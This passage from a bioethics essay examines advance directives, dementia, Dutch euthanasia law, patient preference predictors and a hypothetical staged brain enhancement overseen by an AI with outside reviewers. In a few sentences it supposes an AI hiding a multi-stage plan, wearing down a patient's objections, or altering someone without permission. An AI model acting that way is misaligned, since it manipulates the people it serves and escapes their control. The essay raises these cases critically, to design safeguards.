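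They think a psychological theory would imply the opposite, because a patient with severe dementia has almost no memories linking her to her earlier self. But Parfit's version requires only overlapping chains of connection, and Alzheimer's usually breaks those links slowly, so Margo today may be strongly connected to Margo last week. The chain becomes doubtful only late in the disease, when there is little psychology left to connect. By then it is more natural to say that a person has faded away than that a new one has arrived.

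Dworkin admits that if the later Margo were nevertheless a new person, he would have to abandon many of his arguments, because nobody's autonomy includes deciding whether someone else lives. It would also follow, strangely, that Margo's husband, if she had one, would be a widower, and that her savings would belong to her heirs, although the new woman would need them for her care.

In *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, Govind Persad (2019) argues that the directive could hold even in this case, because people have posthumous rights over their bodies. People can already decide what happens to their organs after death, so perhaps the earlier Margo could decide what happens to her body after she no longer exists as a person. But nobody is living in a body donated to science. If the new woman is a person, or can at least suffer and enjoy things, her claim to the body she lives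 in seems much stronger than that of someone who no longer exists.

McMahan's discount raises a related problem even if Margo remains the same person, because the earlier Margo's stake in her later life shrinks as her connection to it weakens. But Byers reports that McMahan still sides with the directive, describing a person with late-stage dementia as "barely there at all" and giving her present interests little weight too.

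### A death in The Hague's courts

Margo's directive was imaginary. In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, acted on a real one, and went further than withholding antibiotics.

Wijsbek and Nys call the patient Mrs Cornel. She was 74 and had been married for over fifty years. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. When doctors diagnosed her in 2012, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home but was "still passably conscious". In 2015 she changed this to "when I deem the time is right". The new wording appears to require a decision that she would soon be unable to make. Wijsbek and Nys explain that the Royal Dutch Medical Association still expected patients to confirm such requests, and a geriatrician had told her so.

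Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home against her will in March 2016. She cried often, hit the staff, and walked the corridors at night banging on doors in search of her husband. About twenty times a day, she said she wanted to die. But when Arends asked whether to help her die, Mrs Cornel said that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and Mrs Cornel never said yes.

Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family. They all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably, could not decide for herself, and met the conditions in her directive. On the day, Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her what was about to happen. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the drug that would put her into a coma, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends judged the movement a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

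Prosecutors charged Arends with terminating life on request and, alternatively, with murder. The district court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, holding that a doctor need not ask an incompetent patient to confirm a valid written request. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020.

Under Dutch law, a written request can take the place of a spoken one when the patient can no longer decide. The doctor must still meet the other requirements of the Euthanasia Act, including that the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. So a written request alone would not allow a doctor to end the life of a patient as happy as Margo. Even when the requirements are met, a doctor may decline to act on the request.

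Margo's doctors would have to choose between her earlier and later selves, but the courts didn't face the same choice with Mrs Cornel, because her old instructions and her present suffering both supported euthanasia. Her answers to Arends did not, but Wijsbek and Nys argue that she no longer understood what euthanasia was. They also distinguish directives that refuse treatment from those that request euthanasia. Treating someone against their will violates their autonomy, but declining to kill them on request does not, since nobody has a right to be killed by a doctor.

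The law in England and Wales sets a similar limit. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a directive can't authorise a doctor to end a patient's life. It can refuse life-sustaining treatment, and doctors must follow that refusal if the person put it in writing, signed it before a witness and stated that it applied even if their life was at risk. But the directive becomes invalid if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it. The Act does not expressly require the person to still have capacity at that point, so Margo's doctors might argue that her asking for the antibiotics was enough to invalidate the directive.

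### Binding oneself to treatment

Homer's Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begged for release. Dworkin compares the Jehovah's Witness to Ulysses. In psychiatry, a person who makes a "Ulysses contract" while well instructs doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they refuse.

Someone with bipolar disorder might sign a contract committing her to treatment in future episodes, after two episodes of mania in which she spent her savings and turned her doctors away. Her case for binding herself is much stronger than Margo's. She has already been manic, so she can foresee that state well. The treatment should restore her ability to decide, and she can then cancel the contract if she thinks it was a mistake. Dresser's worry that directives prevent people from revising their preferences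 therefore applies much less to her.

The hard cases come at the start of an episode. A contract is most useful when the person is sleeping badly and making large plans but hasn't yet done any damage, and at that stage she may still be competent. If so, she is like the Witness who begs for blood while competent, and Dworkin's argument would let her refuse. Doctors who wait until she is clearly incompetent respect that refusal but may be too late to save her job. One could reply that she is entitled to bind her competent self too, as people do when they sign a mortgage, but a mortgage doesn't allow the bank to medicate them against their will.

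Dutch mental health law recognises a "self-binding declaration", in which a patient sets out when doctors may treat them compulsorily. In England and Wales, people can use an advance decision under the Mental Capacity Act only to refuse treatment, not to require it.

Ruth could use such a contract for her implant. It might say that if she sleeps less than four hours a night for a week and spends more than a month's salary, her doctors may lower the current over her objections until she can discuss it. Specific signs like these make it harder for someone to call her manic when she is only being annoying. The manic DBS patient did the opposite. While competent, he asked to be committed under an arrangement that would keep him manic and unable to make his own decisions.

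### Predicting what the patient would have said

Most people never sign an advance directive. For patients without one, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, in 2024. This would be a language model trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails, messages and earlier treatment decisions. When the patient couldn't decide for themselves, doctors or relatives would describe the options to the model, and it would predict which one the patient would have chosen. This could help relatives who don't know what the patient wanted or who disagree about it.

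Tests so far have covered an easier task than predicting one person's choices. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) reports that in earlier work GPT-4 predicted average patient choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, but leaves open whether such models can predict individual choices. If 70 per cent of patients would accept a certain kidney for transplant, a program that always predicts "accept" is right about 70 per cent of them but wrong about every patient who would refuse, and those are the patients for whom a personal predictor would be most useful.

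*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes a test closer to the individual case. It used 50 synthetic patients, built from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each chose between two treatments in 48 questions. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 had to predict 20 answers it hadn't been shown. This measures whether a model can continue a pattern of choices. A P4 would have to infer the pattern from everyday messages, such as those about holidays and gas bills. The test also doesn't cover patients who develop dementia or change their minds.

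Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4, but even a more accurate model may fill gaps in its information about the patient with its own biases. Language models assess the risks and benefits of the same treatment differently when asked to take a different person's perspective, so a prediction can depend on how the question describes the patient.

A prediction is also not a decision. Dworkin insists that precedent autonomy requires an actual past choice about the circumstances the patient is now in. If others choose what would best fit her character, they are shaping her life for her, however well they know her. On his view, even a perfect P4 could give evidence about Margo's interests but wouldn't have the authority of her own choice. Marchegiani concluded in 2026 that P4s are either unhelpful or unnecessary, which fits Margo's case fairly well. If she had signed a directive covering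 contented dementia, nobody would need a prediction, and if she had never thought about it, her old emails might contain nothing to base one on.

A P4 also has to represent the patient at a particular time. Ruth fell ill at 41 and is now 52, so much of her surviving email probably dates from her depression. A model trained on all of it might accurately predict that she would refuse treatment because she expected nothing to help. Using only what she wrote before she was 41 would leave out eleven years in which she may have learned something about what she can bear. The designer can't determine from her writing alone which period the model should represent.

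It is sensible to train a separate model on each period and show where their predictions differ. If Ruth at 38 and Ruth at 50 would both have accepted the implant, the choice of period doesn't matter. If only one would have, her sister and doctors should know that before anyone tells them what Ruth would have wanted.

### Refusing to be changed back

In the reverse case, Daniel writes before his enhancement, "If I come to despise people who think slowly, undo it." Two years later he does despise them. He is content, fully understands the old instruction, and refuses to let anyone carry it out.

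He resembles Margo a little, in that both are happy in a condition their earlier selves rejected. Their happiness is weak evidence that either of them is better off, because the condition helped to produce it.

But all three writers would let the enhanced Daniel refuse to change back. Jaworska's test is whether he can value things, and he can. Dresser's concerns about foresight and present welfare both favour the man who has lived with the enhancement and likes it. Even Dworkin, who defends the earlier self most strongly, does so only when the later self has lost the capacity to decide. Daniel is like the Witness who changes his mind while competent. So the comparison with dementia can't justify forcing a competent person to change back.

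A break with a person's earlier values is a reason to examine their capacity for autonomy, but it doesn't establish that they have lost it. One passage in Dworkin might suggest otherwise, since he says that choices "radically discontinuous" with earlier values may perhaps show that someone has lost this capacity. If an AI applied this to Daniel, it could declare him incompetent simply because the enhancement had worked. It would have to say the same of a banker who becomes a monk.

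Den Hartogh's comparison with Saul and Paul exposes a weakness in Daniel's position. In a note on the comparison, Wijsbek and Nys stress that Paul actively revoked his old values rather than merely finding himself with new ones. Daniel may have merely found himself with new ones. One month he no longer felt patient with slow pupils, though he had never decided that such patience was a mistake. Unlike Margo, however, he can still consider the matter. Someone can show him what he wrote and ask why he now thinks it was wrong.

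His answer may be poor. If he says only that slow people bore him, that is a good reason to doubt that he has learned anything, but it doesn't entitle anyone to operate on him. Competent people don't have to justify their values to keep their brains as they are, and if they did, whoever judged the justifications would have enormous power. Undoing the enhancement would also be a transformative intervention. It would take away the interests and friendships he has formed since, and he hasn't consented to it.

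Daniel's earlier instruction can't compel the reversal, but it still counts against the people and the AI that offered him the change. They should warn the next person that someone who feared this outcome ended up with it and then refused to have it reversed. If the AI had changed Daniel without his permission, his present refusal wouldn't excuse that either. The penalty should fall on whoever was responsible for the AI, because forcing a reversal on Daniel would punish the victim.

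Dementia is a closer comparison when the intervention has damaged the capacity to decide. Suppose the enhancement had instead left Daniel docile and pleased with everything. He might pass an ordinary competence test, because he can explain what the reversal involves and say he doesn't want it. Dworkin separates this ability to handle information about a particular decision from the general capacity to judge decisions by a conception of one's own life. An independent doctor could test for that general capacity by asking Daniel what would make him want to go back. If he can't imagine anything that would, or agrees with whatever the last person suggested, his refusal carries little more authority than Margo's happiness.

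Even then, the docile Daniel differs from Margo, because doctors can't restore her judgement. If they could safely restore his, the instruction he wrote beforehand would work like a Ulysses contract. They could act on it just far enough to let him decide, and then ask him what he wanted. If he still wanted the enhancement back, they would have to take him seriously. If they couldn't restore his judgement, they would face the same dilemma as with Margo, and would first have to ask whether he still valued anything.

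A directive's force also depends on whether the intervention is finished. Wijsbek and Nys distinguish refusing treatment from demanding action, and on that distinction a directive has more force when it asks doctors to stop something. Reversing Daniel's enhancement would take a new operation, so a directive to reverse it would demand action. Ruth's implant delivers current every day, so an instruction to switch it off if she became manic and could no longer decide would be a refusal of further treatment. But if she had written while depressed that she never wanted to be "one of those cheerful people", and then recovered, she could revoke the instruction.

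## Making the offer in stages, with tests and a way back

If Daniel is still competent after the change, nobody may force him to reverse it, so most of his safeguards must be in place beforehand. He can record what he wants to keep, try the change briefly, take it in stages, agree when it must stop, bring in outside reviewers and make sure there is a way back, though each of these safeguards can fail.

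### Three hazards of changing a mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Changing Emotions* (2009) argues that such changes are much harder than they sound. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considers a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, in mind as well as body. Yudkowsky says that if he himself were changed this way all at once, he wouldn't call the woman who woke up "me". A gradual change avoids that problem but has other hazards.

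The halfway states may not work, because evolution produced brains that function at either end of the change but never had to produce one that functions in between. Daniel could face a milder version of this problem. If the AI improved his memory before it steadied his moods, he might spend months vividly remembering every insult.

Yudkowsky thinks of a memory as a pattern recorded for particular brain circuits, so changing someone's circuits may also leave them baffled or horrified by their own past. An enhanced Daniel might remember being delighted when a pupil finally understood fractions, but not understand why. Yudkowsky's remedy is to keep the old circuits alongside the new ones, which would require a more complex brain than any human has.

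The last hazard is that the changed person may not want to go back. Yudkowsky asks why the man's plan to return after a week should bind the woman he has become.

One reader, a trans woman, replied that the example assumes too much about brains being male or female from birth, and compared changing gender to changing religion. Her criticism of the example is fair, but it does less to weaken the concern about the hazards, which arise from any large, direct change to the brain. Another reader suggested that you can simply decide the new person is still you. That might settle what Daniel calls himself, but it wouldn't help him understand why he used to love teaching.

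### A record of what to keep

Daniel should begin by writing down what he wants to keep, so that there is a fixed record to compare him with later. He should describe conduct, because "patience" is hard to check, but his colleagues can see whether he still stays behind with pupils who haven't understood.

Photographs or a diary could add detail. Turner and Schneider discuss "lifelogs", such as photographs taken at intervals by a small camera worn around the neck. On a psychological view of identity, a lifelog could strengthen continuity by bringing back memories that the person would otherwise lose. It may do less for narrative identity, because software that arranges the pictures into a story takes over the person's work. So Daniel should write the record himself, with the AI only asking questions.

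The record fails if it leaves out something he takes for granted, which would show up if his friends miss a trait he never listed. It can also fail if he comes to read it differently. The enhanced Daniel might believe, for example, that handing slow pupils over to an app is patient. To detect this, he could mark which of twenty short classroom scenes show impatience, first at the start and again at every stage. If he marks far fewer scenes later on, his idea of patience has changed.

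### A trial period

A trial can teach Daniel some things that no description could. He might take a short-acting version for six weeks, wait for it to wear off, and then decide. If he still wants the change a month after the effects have gone, that is much better evidence than his enthusiasm while they lasted. If he wants it only during the trial, the treatment may be causing his approval. But afterwards he may have trouble understanding what he enjoyed, so he should keep notes during the trial and read them once it has worn off.

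The trial may have lasting effects. For example, he could say something to a friend in week three that the friend never forgives. If his results don't return to their starting levels after the treatment wears off, the trial has already changed him. The trial may also be too short or too mild to reveal slow effects. Results that are still changing in the final week suggest this, but stable results don't rule it out, because some effects take years to appear.

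People also tend not to think about how a trial will end. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 publications on removing brain and spinal implants. It describes interviews with people who joined trials of brain stimulators, often hoping for relief, without thinking much about the long-term consequences. Before Daniel's trial begins, he should know what will happen after it ends, including if he loved it and wants to continue.

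### Stages and stopping rules

Taking the change in stages limits how much can go wrong before somebody notices. Daniel should be able to live in each stage permanently, because the process may stop there. This requirement addresses Yudkowsky's first hazard as far as possible, and it restricts the order of the stages. For example, steadier moods should come before better memory. Some enhancements may have no tolerable halfway point, and staging can't make those safe. The sign would be that people report a problem, such as confusion or sleeplessness, partway through the change but not before or after it.

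Each check should compare Daniel with his original record as well as with the previous stage, because small changes can add up to a loss that stage-to-stage comparisons miss.

Daniel and the clinic should agree on the stopping rules before the first stage, while he can still say what would horrify him. A useful rule specifies a measurement, a limit and what happens if he crosses it. The rule can forbid the AI and the clinic to take him further, so it doesn't need to give anyone power over him.

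Frequent checks will produce false alarms. Suppose the AI checks eight traits at each of five stages, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of showing a loss that isn't real. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). Requiring the same trait to fail again a month later reduces this to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.9975⁴⁰), but it also misses more real losses. If one check detects a real loss 80 per cent of the time, two checks in a row will detect it only 64 per cent of the time. A reasonable compromise is to pause the intervention after one failed check and stop it if the repeat check also fails.

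Stopping rules usually fail because people rewrite them once they become inconvenient. If the clinic logs every amendment with its date, it is easy to see which ones followed a failed check, and those need a very good explanation.

Checking can also do harm. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen people who had received an implant that used AI to predict epileptic seizures. The implant recorded brain activity and sent warnings to a handheld device so people could take medication or get somewhere safe. Four of the six gained confidence. But one woman had never really thought of herself as epileptic, and her device was "always beeping and always red". She constantly felt sick and different from everyone else, and became depressed.

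Gilbert and colleagues recommend measuring patients' self-image before surgery. They also think that, until more is known, researchers may exclude people whose illness already troubles their self-image. Six interviews are weak grounds for exclusion, but they show that information alone can disturb someone's sense of self. *Narrative Devices*, which re-examines the same interviews, argues that the original analysis took too narrow a view of these effects. Weekly scores for kindness might make Daniel self-conscious about being kind, so the AI should check him no more often than necessary and let him choose which results he sees.

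### Reviewers from outside

Without independent reviewers, the AI would be judging its own work. The reviewers should talk to Daniel directly and see the raw results, because an expert who reads only the AI's summary of him adds very little. They should also be able to block the next stage, and their pay shouldn't depend on whether he continues.

Reviewers may end up approving everything. The clinic can test for this by occasionally including an invented case with a serious problem and seeing whether the reviewers find it.

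Reviewers' caution can also hurt the patient. Vooijs and colleagues report an argument that review boards may consider it ethical to remove an experimental implant when a trial ends, because its benefit hasn't yet been established. By then, the patient may have organised her life around it. The same review found that researchers rarely reported users' views on removal. At least one reviewer should therefore ask what Daniel would lose by stopping.

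### When the way back is a loss

A clinic can remove a device without bringing back the person who agreed to it, and the removal may do new damage.

Another of the six people Gilbert and colleagues interviewed said of the seizure predictor, "it was me, it became me". She appears to be Rita Leggett, whom later papers call patient R. The device's reliable warnings let her bathe and bake safely, sleep better and make decisions without worrying about the next seizure. In 2013 the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money and advised participants to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy her implant, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by jmason.ie (2024). She was the last person in the trial to give up the implant.

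The article says this was very much against her will, while Vooijs and colleagues say she finally consented. Both could be true, because she had no realistic way to keep a device that nobody would maintain. She described switching it off as the start of a period of mourning. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), based on interviews with her over six years, reports lasting trauma and calls hers the first known case of its kind.

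This is still only one case, and Leggett also lost her protection against seizures. Some of her distress may have been fear of another seizure, which would be a serious harm but a different one from losing part of herself, and nobody can now separate the two. Vooijs and colleagues found no study that had systematically assessed patients' psychological state before and after removal.

Other evidence suggests that people with different devices can react as she did. A participant in a trial of DBS for depression felt that removal would take away the treatment keeping her alive. *Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* (2025) draws on patients in trials for brain injury and obsessive-compulsive disorder to argue that if stimulation has given people back their identity, failing to continue it metaphorically steals that identity. Removal can also be physically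 dangerous. A few Parkinson's patients nearly died of withdrawal after losing their stimulators.

Removing an implant requires new consent because it is another operation with its own risks, which the old consent didn't cover. The researchers who reported Leggett's case propose that a patient and an implant can together form a new legal person, who must consent before anyone removes the implant. The need for new consent doesn't depend on there being a new person, and treating the enhanced Daniel as one would raise questions about who owns his house.

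An offer that includes a way back should therefore also include a way to keep the change. Before Daniel starts, somebody should set aside enough money both to reverse the change and to maintain it. Some ethicists object that lifelong support could make research too expensive. That objection is strong for someone like Ruth, who has run out of treatments and might then never get the implant. It is weaker for Daniel, because if a company can't afford to support him afterwards, he can go on living a life he likes without the change.

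If patients were asking to buy their own implants, this safeguard would have failed. An earlier sign of failure would be a company that can't say who will replace the battery in ten years.

### Laws and proposed rights

Leggett's case exposed what *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) calls a regulatory gap about what researchers and sponsors owe patients after a trial. Some newer rules address related problems.

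In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It isn't legally binding, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests it could become a starting point for binding laws. Under the Recommendation, states should ban direct or indirect pressure on people to enhance themselves with neurotechnology, as well as enhancements that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity. People should also be free to decide at any time whether to use the technology. A brochure from three national commissions for UNESCO adds that consumer devices should have simple ways to opt out and healthy children shouldn't receive neurotechnology just to improve their performance.

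The ban on pressure would help Daniel if his school began to favour enhanced teachers. The ban on undermining identity is harder to apply. If "identity" means numerical identity, the ban covers hardly any enhancement of a living brain. If it means narrative identity, the ban might forbid a change that Daniel understands and wants. The brochure defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, which may not include a drug. Being able to opt out also protects Daniel less once the treatment has altered his brain than it protects someone who can take off a headset.

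Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had pushed for the amendment, later brought a case against Emotiv, a US company whose headset had recorded his brain activity. In August 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the company to erase his data (Spichak, 2025, *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*).

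The case was about data, not whether anyone may change a person's character, but it bears on the records that staged change would produce. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, explain that research on brain data requires specific consent, which a company can't infer from a customer's acceptance of its terms. Girardi couldn't export his own recordings without a paid account. Daniel should own his record and test results, and a company that wants to use them to design its next enhancement should ask him separately.

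*Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* reports that a bill that would limit brain interventions remains stalled. For now, the amendment is more a statement of principle than a working regulation.

Advocates want further "neurorights". The proposals listed in *Cognitive frontiers* include rights to mental integrity, identity and agency. The report of Leggett's case favours a right to psychological continuity, which would protect people's identity and mental life "from unconsented external alteration by third parties", as quoted in the Star-Telegram.

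Critics doubt that people need new rights. *Neurorights in the Constitution* reports that some researchers thought the Chilean amendment redundant because the constitution already protected privacy. *Neurorights*, which compares reforms in several countries, reports a similar argument that existing protections for privacy, mental integrity and personal data could achieve some of what new rights would. Rafael Yuste, the neurobiologist who helped draft Chile's provision, told Spichak that some of the criticism is "poorly informed".

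The charge of redundancy is persuasive about brain data but less so about changes to character, since an AI could make Ruth reckless without revealing anything private about her. A right to mental integrity would clearly forbid the AI to raise her current without permission. A right to continuity might also have helped Leggett, although a court would have had to decide whether that right obliged a bankrupt company's creditors to maintain her implant. Neither right would help Daniel decide which changes to accept, because both protect people from changes they haven't agreed to.

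### What AI developers have published

Developers' guidelines apply to the AI making the offer. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* commits the company not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda".

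Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes the document's instruction that Claude care about users' long-term wellbeing as well as what they want now.

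The principle about steering is another reason to show Daniel the whole plan at the start, because an AI that plans four stages but mentions only the first has a hidden agenda. The principle about flourishing is harder to follow, because what counts as flourishing for Daniel depends on whether the AI uses his values from before or after the enhancement. An AI that used the enhanced Daniel's values could wear down his objections while sincerely believing it was serving his long-term interests.

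### An illustration: Daniel's enhancement in four stages

The following protocol is invented for illustration. The enhancement is a set of daily drugs that wear off within about a month of the last dose. Before anything begins, the AI shows Daniel its forecast for the complete change, including the friends he might lose, but makes no recommendation. He waits three weeks, talks to someone who refused the same offer, and decides to go ahead.

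One of the five things his record lists to keep is his patience with slow pupils. Two teachers from another school watch recordings of his lessons, with the dates hidden and the order shuffled, and rate his patience from 0 to 10. He also marks 12 of the 20 classroom scenes as showing impatience.

Daniel, the clinic and an outside reviewer agree that the clinic won't start another stage if his patience falls below 6 at two checks a month apart. Each stage starts with a ten-week probation. If he fails it, the clinic returns him to the previous stage's dose. If he passes, the clinic must keep supplying the new dose for as long as he wants it, and pays for it from a fund that it can't spend on anything else.

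| Step | Patience | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 8 | Begin the trial |
| Six weeks on a mild version, then six weeks off | 8 | He still wants the change, so go on |
| Stage 1: steadier moods | 8 | Go on |
| Stage 2: better memory | 7 | Go on |
| Stage 3: faster reasoning | 5, and 5 again a month later | Halt |
| Stage 4: a wider range of feeling | – | Not offered |

At stage 3, Daniel doesn't think anything is wrong. He enjoys his work more than ever, and he says the slow pupils would be better off in another class. But he now marks only 5 of the 20 scenes as impatient, so his standard has shifted along with his behaviour. The trial didn't reveal this because it was short and mild, and his impatience grew over several weeks as his pupils seemed increasingly slow to him.

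If the rule had allowed a drop of two points per stage, comparing each stage only with the one before would also have missed the decline. Daniel's patience fell by one point at stage 2 and by two at stage 3, a total of three points from where he started. The AI had also wrongly forecast a score of 7 for stage 3, which is a second reason to halt, because its forecast for stage 4 depends on the same model of him.

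He objects to losing the stage 3 dose. His competent refusal would be enough to stop an operation, but here the clinic is declining to continue a dose that it supplied on a condition he accepted, and he has had the new reasoning for only ten weeks. He will still feel the loss, so the clinic lowers the dose slowly and the reviewer sees him every week.

Six weeks later, his patience is back to 7. He reads the notes he made at stage 3 and finds some of them contemptuous, although he still agrees with one complaint about how the school groups its pupils. He decides to stay at stage 2. He can ask for stage 3 again, but the AI is not allowed to raise it first. If his patience had stayed at 5, the drug's effects would have been less reversible than the clinic believed, and the clinic should have stopped offering stage 3 to others until it knew why.
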